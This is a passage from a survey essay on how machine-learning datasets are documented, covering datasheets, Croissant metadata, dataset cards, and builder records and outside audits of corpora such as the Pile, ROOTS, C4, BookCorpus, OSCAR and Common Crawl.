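- the uses for which the authors have evidence that the data are valid
- possible effects on society
- whether any of the data are synthetic
- the datasets from which this one derives
- how people or software collected, processed and labelled the data

This list is much closer to what a curator would ask. The item on valid uses is close to fitness for purpose, since authors must say which uses they have established the data work for and which they have not. The items on origins and processing cover most of what PROV records and add explanations that PROV's basic links leave out.

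Leaving out the fields may be grounds for rejection, but NeurIPS does not appear to have published figures on compliance yet. Even full compliance would not show whether the answers are good. Software can check that the field for biases contains text, but an author could pass that check by writing "none known".

Bhardwaj and colleagues proposed a dedicated reviewer for documentation, who could catch such answers. At an hour per dataset, reading the documentation for all 1,995 submissions in 2025 once would take about 2,000 hours, or less than an hour for each of the track's reviewers. This is a modest amount of work, though the reviewers would first need training in curation.

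### Dataset cards on Hugging Face

Most dataset creators never submit their datasets to a conference. *CroissantMiner* (Arda, Yavuz and colleagues, 2026) reports that Hugging Face hosts more than 500,000 public datasets and that users added over 32,000 a month in 2025. Reviewing each new dataset for an hour would take about 190 full-time reviewers.

Xinyu Yang, Weixin Liang and James Zou analyzed all 7,433 dataset cards they found on Hugging Face in 2023. Every section that the site suggests was filled in for 86% of the 100 most downloaded datasets with cards, compared with 7.9% of datasets with cards but no downloads. As with ICPSR's download records, this is only a correlation.

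Even in the popular cards, descriptions of the dataset and its structure made up about 70% of the text. The section on what to consider before using the data, where a reuser would expect to find biases and limitations, made up about 2%. The site has grown greatly since 2023, so these proportions may have changed.

### Letting software write the documentation

Croissant Baker, a tool built by Al Attrach and colleagues, reads a folder of files and writes the core metadata. It took 13 seconds to describe MIMIC-IV, a large collection of hospital records, whereas a person typically needs 15 to 30 minutes to write a Croissant file even for an ordinary dataset. When the team compared the tool's output with reference metadata in several fields, the two agreed on 97 to 100% of items such as data types.

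The tool works so well because the files already contain every structural fact it reports. It can detect that a column contains whole numbers and compute a checksum, but it cannot determine why someone deleted 40 rows. Al Attrach and colleagues therefore keep facts inferred from files separate from explanations that a person supplies.

Arda and colleagues tried to get the explanations from papers instead. They had a language model look for 30 Croissant fields in each of 602 papers about datasets. People checked the model's answers for 102 of the papers. On average, the papers documented 19.2 of the 30 fields.

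More than 90% of the papers discussed the data's uses and limitations, which suggests that authors often include this information in papers but do not copy it into metadata. Fewer than a quarter gave the period of collection or explained missing data. An archive would want these facts about the food survey among the first, and they cannot be extracted from papers that omit them. The percentages are approximate because nobody checked the model's output for the other 500 papers.

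The best system Arda and colleagues tested, Claude Sonnet 4.6 reading the whole paper at once, scored 0.71 out of 1. Systems that split the work into steps did worse, mostly because they missed information that was in the paper. The team did not test the newest models, which may well do better.

People who checked the model's first set of answers flagged fabrication in only about 1.6% of ratings, and incomplete answers over four times as often. But they saw the model's answer before giving their own, so they may have accepted some answers they would not have written themselves. They also disagreed about what some fields meant. They agreed on who counts as a dataset's publisher slightly less often than chance would predict, because some chose the hosting site and others chose the authors' institution or the conference.

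Automatic drafting could save authors a lot of copying and make existing information easier to search. But it may also defeat the main purpose of a datasheet, which is to make creators think. If software fills in "limitations" from a paper, nobody has to consider whether the paper left any out.

### What writers and readers do

In the summer of 2020, Heger and colleagues interviewed 14 machine-learning practitioners who created datasets at one large technology company, asked them to answer all 51 datasheet questions about a recent dataset, and then interviewed them again. Heger and colleagues warn against treating the exercise as an evaluation of datasheets, because the questions came in a 15-page document without the guidance or adaptation that Gebru and colleagues recommend.

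The practitioners thought documentation was useful, particularly when someone left or joined the team. But their employer did not reward it. "My job is to ship stuff," one said. They mostly wanted to know whether company policy allowed them to use a dataset, and gave less thought to whether they should. When asked which tasks their own dataset should not be used for, five said there were none.

They also had trouble writing for outsiders. Many left terms and tools unexplained, and one said the team had never thought of documenting its data clearly enough for outsiders to understand without asking. Others found it hard to think of future uses, as did the scientists at CENS.

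The practitioners often preferred asking someone about a dataset to reading its documentation. One said colleagues would glance at a wiki page and then arrange a meeting because they did not want to read the whole page. Several regarded the code that produced a dataset as its best documentation, since code cannot go out of date the way a separate description can, though code rarely records the reasons for a filter.

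Twelve of the 14 practitioners chose datasets that stayed within one company, so colleagues sharing data could arrange a meeting. Someone who downloads a web corpus from Hugging Face usually can't, and may read the documentation more carefully as a result. With so little sharing outside the company, the study can't show whether this happens.

Karen Boyd's 2021 experiment is more encouraging. Boyd gave data scientists and machine-learning engineers a dataset and a hypothetical use for it, and asked them to think aloud as they worked. Some also received a datasheet. According to Heger and colleagues' summary, participants with a datasheet mentioned ethical problems earlier and more often than those without one.

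Boyd's study is some of the best evidence that documentation can change what readers notice, because it compared people who had documentation with people who didn't. But Boyd also wrote the datasheet, and a busy team might produce a less helpful one. The participants may also have read it more attentively than they would at work. Even an engineer who notices an ethical problem may mention it and use the data anyway. A useful follow-up would repeat the experiment with ordinary datasheets and technical faults, such as a filter that removed most text about medicine, and record whether readers chose a different dataset.

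### One description for many languages

All of these formats depend on creators knowing what "the dataset" is, but several of the practitioners were unsure. Some had combined two or more sources, and one noticed afterwards that the answers were not all about the same source. Web corpora have the same problem on a larger scale, since a single release may contain text in hundreds of languages.

Documentation for the whole collection can be accurate and still mislead someone who needs a single language. Suppose a corpus has a billion documents, of which one million, or 0.1%, are in Yoruba. The language classifier finds all of them, but also labels 0.1% of the other documents as Yoruba by mistake. Its overall accuracy is 99.9%, which would look excellent in a datasheet. The share of the Yoruba portion that is really Yoruba is

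$$\frac{1{,}000{,}000}{1{,}000{,}000 + 999{,}000} \approx 50\%$$

These numbers are invented, but the effect occurs whenever a language is so rare that a small error rate elsewhere produces as many documents as the language itself. A developer of a Yoruba model would not be able to see this problem from the overall figure.

The same applies to other facts about the corpus. A statement that the builders checked samples by hand may be true only of the languages they could read. In a mostly English corpus, a filter's reported removal rate will mostly reflect English, even if the filter removes nearly everything in a language with different punctuation. A list of the languages included would not reveal either problem.

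NeurIPS already recognizes part of this difficulty. It requires authors who submit several datasets together to provide a Croissant file for each and a description of the whole collection. But a corpus in a hundred languages may count as one dataset, in which case its builders could comply with a single file.

*Slice-level documentation*, which describes each language or other important part of a dataset separately, would give reusers the figures they need. A builder would not have to write a full datasheet for every language, because much of the information is the same for all of them. The builder could report, for each language, the number of documents before and after every filter, the classifier's measured error rate, and whether anybody who reads the language had checked a sample. Software can count the documents, but checking samples requires people who know the language. A builder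 who has nobody to check a language can state that in the documentation.

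## What the builders of open web corpora wrote down

A few teams have documented their corpora in far more detail than a dataset card requires. Their records show roughly what a willing builder can find out, and which facts are still missing despite that effort.

### The Pile's datasheet

The Pile is an 825 GiB corpus, mostly in English, that unpaid members of the research group EleutherAI released on 1 January 2021. It combines 22 sources, including web pages, court opinions, patents, film subtitles and emails from the energy company Enron. About a year after the release, *Datasheet for the Pile* (Biderman, Bicheno and Gao, 2022) answered a full set of datasheet questions about the corpus, many of them separately for each source. Separate answers help someone reusing the data much more than one answer for the whole collection.

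The answers can be very precise where EleutherAI selected the data. The team kept the top three answers to each question on Stack Exchange, a question-and-answer network, provided they had at least three upvotes. It converted scientific preprints with version 1.19.2.4 of the program pandoc and discarded any that produced errors.

The answers are much less detailed for text that somebody else had compiled. The entire answer for the film subtitles is "We do not know how the data for OpenSubtitles was collected." The authors also did not know how the court opinions had been collected, and referred readers to the Free Law Project, which had supplied the opinions.

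| Question | Answer | What a reuser can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| How old is the text? | 1996 to 2012 for European Parliament debates; "no idea" for the subtitles; earliest date unknown for the web pages | Use the debates to study a period, and avoid the subtitles |
| How representative is each source? | "No idea" for any of the 22 | Plan their own checks |
| Is any of it copyrighted? | Almost all of Books3, a collection of books, and much of two collections of papers | Leave those sources out |
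| Did people consent? | It varies; the reader should consult an earlier paper | Look up each source |
| Could anyone identify individuals? | "Not applicable" | Nothing, and it may mislead them |
| How will the team announce updates? | "Not applicable" | Little, though another answer says that no updates are planned |

The datasheet can help readers decide whether to use the data even where an answer is unknown. A linguist studying how film dialogue has changed can rule out the subtitles, at least until their dates turn up elsewhere. The answer about Books3 proved more important. Books3 makes up 12% of the Pile's raw size, and *Common Corpus* (Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues, 2025) reports that the host of Books3 removed it after a copyright complaint. Readers of the datasheet already knew of this risk and could use EleutherAI's code to build a version of the Pile without the books.

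When a question does apply, "we do not know" is a better answer than "not applicable". The Pile identifies individuals. It contains half a million emails between Enron employees, and when the team stripped a tag holding each speaker's number, language code and name from the European Parliament debates, they deliberately kept the name. A reuser who checked only the "not applicable" answer would conclude that privacy was not a concern.

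The answer on representativeness errs in the other direction. The Pile's builders may not know how well the medical archive PubMed Central represents medical writing in general, but they do know that they copied every article it held in June 2020, which many reusers would want to know.

The documentation also contains slips that a curator would have queried before accepting the deposit. Two sources have the placeholder "[date]" where a date should be. The team writes that it finished collecting before 1 September 2020, but the posts from the discussion site Hacker News run to about 20 September. The document counts for the 22 sources add up to 146 million, but the stated total is 211 million. The sizes in gigabytes do add up, so the larger figure probably counts documents that the team repeated for training, even though it is labelled "unweighted".

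### ROOTS, the nearest thing to an archive

BigScience was a one-year research project that began in May 2021 and involved over a thousand people. It built ROOTS, a 1.6-terabyte corpus in 46 natural languages and 13 programming languages, to train the open model BLOOM. *The BigScience ROOTS Corpus* (Laurençon, Saulnier and colleagues, 2023) describes a process much closer to the collecting that Jo and Gebru wanted than to an ordinary crawl.

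Participants described sources before anyone collected the text. At events with regional groups such as Masakhane, which works on African languages, they entered 252 sources in a shared catalogue, with at least 21 for each category of language. According to *BLOOM* (2022), the paper on the model, any three people fluent in a language not yet included could add it if they committed to choosing its sources and guiding its processing.

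People had selected and documented the sources for 62% of the final corpus by size. The other 38% came from OSCAR, an existing corpus made from Common Crawl's February 2021 crawl. Laurençon and colleagues say they added OSCAR partly because earlier models had relied heavily on crawled text, and leaving it out would have made BLOOM hard to compare with them. They were also about a third short of the text they needed to make good use of their computing budget.

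ROOTS depended more on crawling than the 62% suggests. People chose the sources in the selected part, but not the individual pages. When participants proposed a website, the team took its pages from 18 of Common Crawl's snapshots rather than visiting the site or asking its owner for a copy. Of the 614 sites it began with, Common Crawl had nothing for 48 and no usable web pages for another 27. After cleaning and dropping very small sites, the team had 147 website datasets left. The selected part also includes WuDao, a Chinese corpus that others had built from the web, which supplies much of the Chinese text.

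Even the part of ROOTS that came from OSCAR is better documented than most corpora. Native speakers set the filter thresholds for each of 13 languages, and Laurençon and colleagues report the share of documents removed in each, from 5.2% in Basque to 48.8% in Bengali, with English at 17.2%. Someone building a Bengali model can therefore look at the Bengali settings to find out why almost half of the crawled documents were removed. The team also asked speakers to list words typical of pornographic spam and to leave out general words about sex. C4's builders had used a single English list, which critics blamed for removing harmless pages.

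Careful selection could not make up for a lack of text. All the African languages together came to about 0.4 gigabytes, compared with 485 gigabytes of English.

### Governance by custodians

BigScience also tried to reproduce an archive's relationship with its depositors. In *Data Governance in the Age of Large-Scale Data-Driven Language Technology*, Jernite, Rogers and colleagues (2022) proposed an international body, the Data Stewardship Organization, in which rights holders and people who appear in language data would help make decisions about it. Institutions hosting the data would sign agreements with its providers on what others may use it for. Participants with ties to Africa and South-East Asia partly motivated the proposal by warning that completely open data can leave communities with none of the benefits.

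The project could not fully establish this body before training began. *BLOOM* explains that the team adopted parts of the plan instead. It asked some providers for permission, including the newspaper *Le Monde*, and kept the sources separate until late in the processing so that it could treat each one differently. It then decided on release source by source, and could distribute 223 of the 498 components given their licences, privacy risks and agreements with custodians. Researchers could apply to study the rest.

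People who reuse ROOTS therefore get less text than people who reuse the Pile, but they know more about the terms for using it. They can choose components by language and source, or leave out the crawl. They can't retrain BLOOM from the public components alone.

The project could get permission from a newspaper because a newspaper has an office that can answer a request. Laurençon and colleagues accept that it is next to impossible to identify the individual contributors to a crawl and ask for their consent. A better-funded project might well have established the governing body, but it would have had the same difficulty getting consent for the 38% of the corpus that was crawled.

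### What code preserves and what it leaves out

Other builders have relied more on code and experiments. *Dolma* (2024) describes a corpus of three trillion English tokens that the Allen Institute for AI built and used to train its earlier OLMo models. The builders listed their goals for the corpus, documented each pipeline, supported their decisions with experimental results, and released both the text and the tools. The institute has continued this practice with Olmo 3's corpus. Hugging Face took a similar approach with FineWeb, an English corpus made from Common Crawl, and its multilingual successor, FineWeb2. It published the code and trained small models to compare processing options.

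Reusers can answer some questions better from such a release than from any datasheet. They can look up a filter's exact threshold, run the filter on their own sample, or remove it and see which documents return. Because the settings are in the program the builders ran, the record doesn't depend on their memory. When the Allen Institute released Dolma 1.7, it also reported that the same model performed better on test tasks with the new version, which gave reusers who cared about those tasks a clear reason to prefer it.

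The engineers Heger and colleagues interviewed might consider this enough, since several regarded code as the best documentation. ROOTS is a good test of that view because its builders published both the code and an explanation of it.

The ROOTS team collected programs from GitHub and filtered them by length and by their share of letters. A bug also restricted the collection to programs under the GPL, a licence that requires anyone who distributes a modified version to share it on the same terms. Laurençon and colleagues report the bug in one sentence. Without that sentence, a reader of the code would naturally assume that the team had wanted only GPL programs. A company that avoids GPL code would want to know about the filter, and a researcher who wants a fair sample of GitHub also needs to know that it was unintended.

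The filter for repetitive documents is an example of a reason that code would not reveal. The program counts every run of $n$ characters in a document. If there are $N$ different runs, and $c_1, c_2, \dots, c_N$ are their counts from largest to smallest, the repetition score is

$$r = \frac{c_1 + c_2 + \dots + c_k}{c_1 + c_2 + \dots + c_N}, \qquad k = \lfloor \sqrt{N} \rfloor .$$

With $n = 3$, the text "ok ok good ok" contains eleven runs of three characters, counting spaces. Nine of these are distinct, so $k = 3$. The three most common runs occur 2, 2 and 1 times, so the score is 5/11.

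The team chose the square root after trying two alternatives. Counting only the most frequent run gave short texts high scores, because one run makes up a large share of a short text. Counting every run that occurred at least twice gave long texts high scores, even when they were not repetitive. The square root worked well for both short and long texts. A later builder who knew only the formula might simplify it and bring back one of these faults.

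The order of steps can matter just as much. To remove menus, the team deleted lines that appeared on many pages of a site. This left only 7 megabytes of one dataset, and a look at examples showed that the program was deleting the articles. The site had changed its page addresses between crawls, so the same article appeared at several addresses and its text looked like a menu. After the team added a step to remove these duplicates first, the dataset came to 134 megabytes. Moving that step later, perhaps to save computing time, could remove about 95% of the text without any error message.

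A later builder can also use the reasons for a rule to judge whether it still applies. Yu and colleagues had a language model judge 5,000 web pages, and it rated 31 to 65% of the pages rejected by common hand-written rules as worth keeping, depending on the rule. The model's ratings may be wrong, but the researchers' training results point to a similar problem. Their smallest model scored higher when trained on text filtered by FineWeb's rules than on unfiltered text (0.147 against 0.133, where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect). Their largest model did no better with the filtered text (0.279 against 0.280).

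A likely explanation is repetition. The rules left only 5.16 billion tokens, so the largest model, which needed 55.9 billion, went through the same text almost eleven times. FineWeb's builders had trillions of tokens and could filter strictly without running short. A team with much less text needs to know about this difference before copying their settings.

FineWeb2's pipeline sets thresholds for each language automatically from statistics of the text, which allows it to cover many more languages than ROOTS. A reuser can see the threshold for Yoruba but can't tell from it whether a Yoruba speaker would agree with it.

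As documentation, code also serves a fairly narrow designated community. An engineer at another laboratory can read it, but the company that wants to draft doctors' notes may have no one who can work out from the code how much medical text the filters removed. Even engineers may not run it. Laurençon and colleagues observe that large projects usually write their own pipelines, because published ones tend to suit the project they were written for.

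### Corpora made from known sources

Builders can avoid some of these difficulties by choosing text whose origin they already know. Common Corpus, from the French company Pleias, contains almost exactly two trillion tokens of public-domain or openly licensed text. Langlais and colleagues record the source address and licence for the vast majority of it, and label each item with its language and collection.

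They could do this because libraries, publishers and governments had already catalogued much of the material. For example, they found scientific papers by searching the OpenAlex catalogue for three kinds of open licence or public-domain status. For old books, they often relied on the institution's assurance that the copyright had expired. Otherwise, they checked when the author lived and when the work was created.

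A reuser can use this information to make decisions that the Pile does not support. The cultural collection records the year of each document, so a historian could train a model only on text written before 1900. If a publisher objected to the use of its papers, a developer could find and remove only those papers.

Some of the records are still guesses, such as the mix of languages, which Langlais and colleagues calculated with a classifier. They also corrected errors in scanned text and filtered out toxic passages, so a document may differ from the one at its recorded address. Licence records can also be wrong, because a site's owner can put a Creative Commons licence on an article that somebody else wrote. This is a risk for the Common Pile, another openly licensed corpus, which includes Common Crawl pages with such licences.

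Using only known sources also limits what a corpus contains. Langlais and colleagues found that less than 2% of the pages from the 1,000 biggest sites in FineWeb overlapped with Common Corpus. They present this as an advantage because their corpus adds material that others lack, but it also means that a developer can't simply replace a web crawl with Common Corpus. It is rich in old books, company filings and legal documents, but a developer who wants a model to handle complaints about phone contracts would need other text. The two models trained on Common Corpus performed about as well as others of their size, but both were small.

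People who reuse a corpus should also be wary of another builder's summary of it. ROOTS includes scientific papers and articles from *Le Monde*, as its builders documented, but Langlais and colleagues mark it in a comparison table as containing only web crawls.

### A chain of derived corpora

Many developers now start from a corpus that someone else has already filtered. In *UltraX*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) used a small language model to edit text from five existing corpora, then trained models of about a billion parameters on the edited text. One of the five was Ultra-FineWeb, which some of the same researchers had earlier built by using a classifier to select documents from FineWeb. A page from this source was therefore processed for FineWeb, Ultra-FineWeb and UltraX before a model trained on it.

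| Step | What happens | What a later reuser may lose |
|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | A crawler saves the page | The author's identity and purpose, unless the page states them |
| FineWeb | Programs extract the text, filter it and remove copies | Layout, rejected pages and the number of copies |
| Ultra-FineWeb | A classifier selects the pages it rates highly | Lower-rated pages, and the original balance of subjects |
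| UltraX | A model deletes, replaces and inserts text | The author's exact words |
| Training | The team trains on 20 billion tokens | Which documents the model saw, unless the team lists them |

Some of these losses are reversible. FineWeb keeps each page's address and the name of the crawl, so users can find the original HTML. Anyone with both FineWeb and Ultra-FineWeb can compare them to see which pages the classifier rejected. But this depends on every builder passing on the identifiers. If one releases only the text, later users have to search for each page by its wording, which later processing may have changed.

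UltraX departs further from the earlier steps because it alters sentences as well as choosing between documents. Zhao and colleagues list copyright notices, menus and advertisements as noise that their model may delete, but a curator would regard a copyright notice as metadata. It may be the only statement on the page of who owns the writing.

The model can also insert lines to restore missing content. Suppose an extraction program mishandled a table and dropped a recipe's oven temperature. The editing model might supply 180°C where the author had written 160°C. The recipe would read better but be wrong, and a reuser who saw only the final text could not tell which line the model had added.

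Zhao and colleagues report better average test scores on all five corpora after editing, so other builders have good reason to adopt the method. Yu and colleagues go further and have a model rewrite some pages entirely. To train the model to choose those pages, the team took pages that a larger model had marked for deletion and scored their educational value from 0 to 5, using a classifier that FineWeb's builders had designed for selecting pages. Any page that scored at least 1 became an example of a page to rewrite, so the FineWeb classifier influenced which pages the model rewrites.

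UltraX does offer an easy way to keep a record of its edits. The editing model produces a short list of instructions, such as deleting lines 12 to 15 or replacing one phrase in line 20, instead of writing out the whole document again, and a separate program carries them out. Zhao and colleagues chose this design mainly because it is faster and more reliable. If a builder published the instructions with an identifier for the unedited document, a reuser could restore the copyright notice and find the oven temperature that the model had added. For pages that a model has rewritten completely, the builder would have to keep the original text as well.

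## What outside audits of web corpora found

Builders can only record what they notice, so other researchers have examined some corpora. An *audit* is an examination of a dataset by people who inspect the data directly rather than relying on its documentation. The best-known audits of web corpora appeared between 2021 and 2024 and covered corpora that are now old enough that we can see which faults were fixed and which ones later developers inherited.

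### Duplicates and licences in BookCorpus

BookCorpus is small enough that simple checks reveal a lot. Its creators, at the University of Toronto and MIT, described it in one paragraph and a table of six statistics. They reported 11,038 free books, each longer than 20,000 words, from the self-publishing site Smashwords. Developers later trained more than thirty language models on it.

*Addressing "Documentation Debt" in Machine Learning Research* (Bandy and Vincent, 2021) provides the datasheet that BookCorpus lacked. The corpus's creators had stopped distributing the files, so Bandy and Vincent downloaded them through a security flaw in the creators' website, then reported the flaw. The word and sentence counts of their copy matched the published ones exactly, so it was probably the original corpus or something very close to it.

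The files held at most 7,185 different books. The collection had one folder for each genre, and the same book often appeared in several folders. 2,930 books appeared more than once, six of them five times. Ninety-eight files were empty, and 655 files fell short of the stated minimum of 20,000 words, which suggests that many books were incomplete.

Many authors had set terms for the use of their books. A sentence asking anyone who did not buy the book to return to Smashwords and buy a copy occurs 788 times, and one forbidding redistribution "for commercial or non-commercial purposes" occurs 111 times. Bandy and Vincent conclude that distributing BookCorpus broke the copyright restrictions on many of the books, though they leave the legal details to specialists.

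Audits need checking too. Bandy and Vincent estimate that about 3,490 authors wrote the books in BookCorpus, but their calculation swaps two digits in the number of books, using 7,815 instead of 7,185. The correct number gives an estimate of about 3,210.

When the audit appeared, the creators had published no corrections and were telling visitors to their website to collect their own copy from Smashwords. Shawn Presser had done roughly that in 2020, and EleutherAI included the resulting 17,868 books in the Pile. The new version also contained duplicates. The Pile later went offline, according to *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026), and the openly licensed Common Pile replaced it. The licensing problem therefore outlasted the original corpus by several years.

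### Where C4's text came from, and what its word list removed

Google made C4 from Common Crawl's April 2019 snapshot. It published the scripts but not the corpus, and running the scripts cost thousands of dollars. Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, paid to run them and publicly released three versions of the corpus. One used only the language filter, another used every filter, and the third used every filter except the banned-word list.

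Google's patent search contributed more text to C4 than any other website, and another patent site was in the top ten. More than a tenth of the patents came from offices that require a language other than English. Google translates such patents by machine, so C4 probably includes some machine-translated English that models learn from as though people had written it. The auditors also drew attention to text from US military sites, which came to 34 million tokens, or only about one token in 4,600.

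Dodge and colleagues looked up the server locations of 175,000 random web addresses to estimate where pages came from. Just over half were in the United States. India had 3.4% as many pages as the United States, and Nigeria had 0.03%, although both have tens of millions of English speakers. Server location is a weak guide to who wrote a page, since a newspaper in Lagos may rent space on a server in Virginia. The true gap is probably smaller, but unlikely to be zero.

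C4 also contained text from *benchmarks*, the standard tests for comparing models. For one summarization test, 24.9% of the reference answers appeared in C4 word for word, so a model could score well by remembering them. In another test, the model has to say whether a sentence answers a question. C4 contained 53.6% of the sentences, which came from Wikipedia, but only 1.8% of the questions. The 53.6% overlap is less serious than it looks, because C4 did not contain the answers for a model to memorize.

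The most influential findings concern C4's list of banned words, which somebody had originally compiled to stop a search engine from suggesting rude ones. Comparing the versions with and without this filter shows its effect:

| | Without the word list | With the word list | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | 395 million | 365 million | 8% |
| Tokens | 198 billion | 156 billion | 21% |

The removed documents averaged about 1,400 tokens, compared with about 430 for those that stayed, probably because a single banned word was enough to remove a document and longer documents have more chances to contain one. The filter would therefore have been more likely to remove court rulings or whole novels than product descriptions.

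Dodge and colleagues sorted 100,000 of the removed documents into 50 groups by vocabulary. Only 16 groups, with 31% of the documents, were largely sexual. Others were about medicine, law or politics. The filter was especially likely to remove pages that mentioned sexual orientation. In a small sample that the auditors read, most of these pages were the offensive or sexual material the filter was meant to remove, but 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" were neither offensive nor sexual.

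The auditors then used a classifier to estimate each document's variety of English. The word list had removed 42% of the documents labelled African American English and 32% of those labelled Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those labelled White-aligned English.

Later work has made the 42% harder to interpret. For *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) asked three native speakers of African American English to judge 1,054 of the C4 texts that the same classifier had selected. The speakers found features of the variety in only 45% of texts in the confidence band where the classifier did best, and in 23% of texts in its highest confidence band. Many of the texts without these features were lists of search terms or rappers' names. The 42% therefore cannot be the share of Black Americans' writing that the filter removed. But Deas and colleagues also used separate software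 to look for grammatical features, such as the missing "is" in "he running". Every feature was rarer after the filter, so the direction of the original finding holds up, though its size is uncertain.

Dodge and colleagues advised builders not to use such lists. Some later teams changed their methods. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) describes screening out adult sites by web address, after its team found that common lists of blocked sites included popular blogging platforms. But other kinds of filter can have a similar bias. Deas and colleagues tested 16 and found that most were more likely to keep mainstream White English than African American English.

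Developers also went on using C4. *BloombergGPT* (2023) describes a financial model for which C4 made up 19.48% of the training data. The paper cites the audit's finding about patents and describes C4's text as high quality. Using C4 may have been reasonable, since patents might not harm a financial model much. Documentation is supposed to inform such choices in roughly this way, though here the facts came from outsiders.

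Published descriptions of C4 disagree even on its basic filtering rules. Dodge and colleagues report that C4 excluded lines with fewer than three words and pages with fewer than five sentences. *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (2024) gives the minimums as five words per line and three sentences per page. Anyone rebuilding the corpus from a written description would need to check the code.

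### Languages the builders could not read

C4 is in English, which its builders and auditors could read. For *Quality at a Glance* (2021), Kreutzer, Caswell and colleagues recruited 51 volunteers, who together knew about 70 languages, to check multilingual corpora. The team took up to 100 random lines from each of 205 language collections in five public datasets. For each line, one person recorded whether it was usable, in the wrong language, or not language at all.

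Fifteen collections had no usable lines in the sample, and 87 had fewer than half. Three of the datasets contain sentence pairs for training translation systems, and a pair counted as usable only if the translation was correct. OSCAR and mC4 contain ordinary text for pretraining.

| Dataset | Languages audited | Usable, counting each language equally | Usable, weighted by size | Languages under half usable |
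|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCAligned (pairs) | 65 | 29% | 54% | 44 |
| ParaCrawl (pairs) | 21 | 76% | 83% | 4 |
| WikiMatrix (pairs) | 20 | 24% | 51% | 19 |
| OSCAR | 51 | 87% | 99% | 11 |
| mC4 | 48 | 72% | 93% | 9 |

The difference between the two percentages helps explain why hardly anyone had reported the problem. English made up 43% of the sentences in OSCAR, which helped raise the corpus's overall figure to 99%. Developers also tended to test their corpora on English and other large languages.

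Much of the text labeled as Shona, a language of Zimbabwe, in mC4 was Kinyarwanda, which is spoken mainly in Rwanda. Much of the text labeled as Hawaiian was Twi, from Ghana. Another dataset, which Kreutzer and colleagues checked only for wrong labels, had 48 collections labeled as sign languages that contained written text in other languages, mostly English or Spanish. They were probably mislabeled because the original web pages included videos with sign-language interpreters.

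A sample of 100 lines is enough to find faults this large. If none of the 100 is usable, we can be about 95% confident that less than 3% of the whole collection is usable. The estimate is much less precise for collections of middling quality, where it could easily be off by ten percentage points. Kreutzer and colleagues concentrated on the smallest languages, so the proportion of bad collections across all the languages in these datasets would be lower than they found.

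*Quality at a Glance* argues that people can find serious problems in text in a language they do not speak. Volunteers who used dictionaries and web searches agreed with speakers 79% of the time about whether a line from CCAligned was usable. Someone who does not speak Lingala can still see that a line of broken characters is not Lingala, but will find it harder to notice that fluent text is in a closely related language or to judge whether it sounds natural.

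The team tried to clean the worst CCAligned collections with a better language classifier. The typical share of correct lines rose from 14% to 44%, but the classifier also discarded 77.5% of the good lines. For a language with only a few thousand good sentences, that may leave too little to train on.

In 2022, OSCAR's builders, some of whom took part in the audit, released a rebuilt version that kept whole documents together and annotated their quality (*Towards a Cleaner Document-Oriented Multilingual Crawled Corpus*, 2022). FineWeb2 now covers over a thousand languages. Its builders say they could not test each one, and ask users to review the filtering for the languages they care about.

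In *Can an Agent Debug a Web Corpus?*, Šuppa, Vykopal and Kopčan (2026) had a language model explore the 26.5 million Slovak documents and write rules to pick out suspicious groups. A native speaker then labelled samples without knowing which rule had selected them. The largest group was a machine-generated content farm, a network of sites that mass-produce pages. Its 1.4 million documents, on two free hosting services, made up 5.3% of the Slovak documents and 12.3% of the words. The speaker judged 14 of the 19 sampled pages defective.

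The model also flagged a group of pages as a machine-translation farm, but the speaker found a fault in only one of 14 pages. Without the speaker, a developer might have deleted about 70,000 acceptable documents. The language model was less essential, since showing it a well-chosen sample of documents led to more confirmed problems at less than half the cost. Šuppa and colleagues cite other 2026 audits, of Lombard and of non-English Wikipedias, that also found faults worth fixing.

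### What Common Crawl's staff knew

C4, CCAligned, OSCAR and mC4 all come from Common Crawl, so they lack whatever its crawler misses. *A Critical Analysis of the Largest Source for Generative AI Training Data* (Baack, 2024) examines Common Crawl as an organization rather than its files. Baack, who works at the Mozilla Foundation, interviewed Common Crawl's director and its main crawl engineer for about 40 minutes each in mid-2023, and also drew on the organization's mailing list, website and presentations.

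For years the crawler relied heavily on lists of addresses donated by companies, including a search engine startup called blekko. Since 2017 it has chosen pages almost entirely by harmonic centrality, with an adjustment that favors pages it has not visited recently. By August 2023 the organization had recorded 25 billion addresses. It stopped each crawl at about three billion pages because the director believed that going further down the ranking would bring in more junk. About half of the addresses in each crawl had also been in an earlier one.

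The staff knew about several biases. The crawler runs from the United States, so sites that offer several languages often send it the English version. Facebook and a growing number of news publishers block it. The staff choose not to remove hate speech, because somebody may want to study it. They make an exception for spam and intervene by hand when the crawler gets stuck in a network of junk sites.

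Many people nevertheless describe Common Crawl as a copy of the internet. The engineer called this "absolutely not true" but thought the collection "reasonably representative". That second claim seems hard to test, since neither interviewee knew how big the web is.

Baack argues that model developers share the mistaken belief and therefore treat a mostly English selection of pages as if it represented everyone. The evidence for this is weaker than for the claims about Common Crawl, because Baack deliberately did not interview developers and relied on what they had published. Developers may still assume the crawl is complete, even if they discard most of it and so clearly don't think it is clean.

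Baack recommended that Common Crawl document its limits more prominently, and Common Crawl now publishes counts of the addresses it knew about but did not fetch. The organization has also become more important. In a submission to a British consultation, it estimated that it supplies 70 to 90% of the training tokens for nearly all large language models. This figure is hard to verify because most leading companies do not publish their sources, and Common Crawl has an interest in showing that it matters.

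Researchers still use the collection as a substitute for the web, some of them carefully. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) treats it as the best available version of "the crawlable web", a much narrower claim than calling it the entire internet, and counts only the 58% of captures with enough readable text. But if AI-generated sites attract fewer links than others, the crawler will find fewer of them, and the study's estimates will be too low.

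Baack also identified a reason why faults persist in filtered versions of Common Crawl such as C4. Their builders make them to train a model and then move on, so nobody is responsible for correcting the corpus when critics find faults. Baack suggested setting up organizations dedicated to filtering Common Crawl and keeping the results up to date.

### Illegal images in LAION-5B

One builder, the German non-profit LAION, did withdraw and correct a corpus after release. The corpus, LAION-5B, consists of about 5.85 billion links to images with their captions, taken from Common Crawl. Developers used parts of it to train the image generator Stable Diffusion. It is an image dataset, but its builders, like those of text corpora, had collected far more than anyone could look at.

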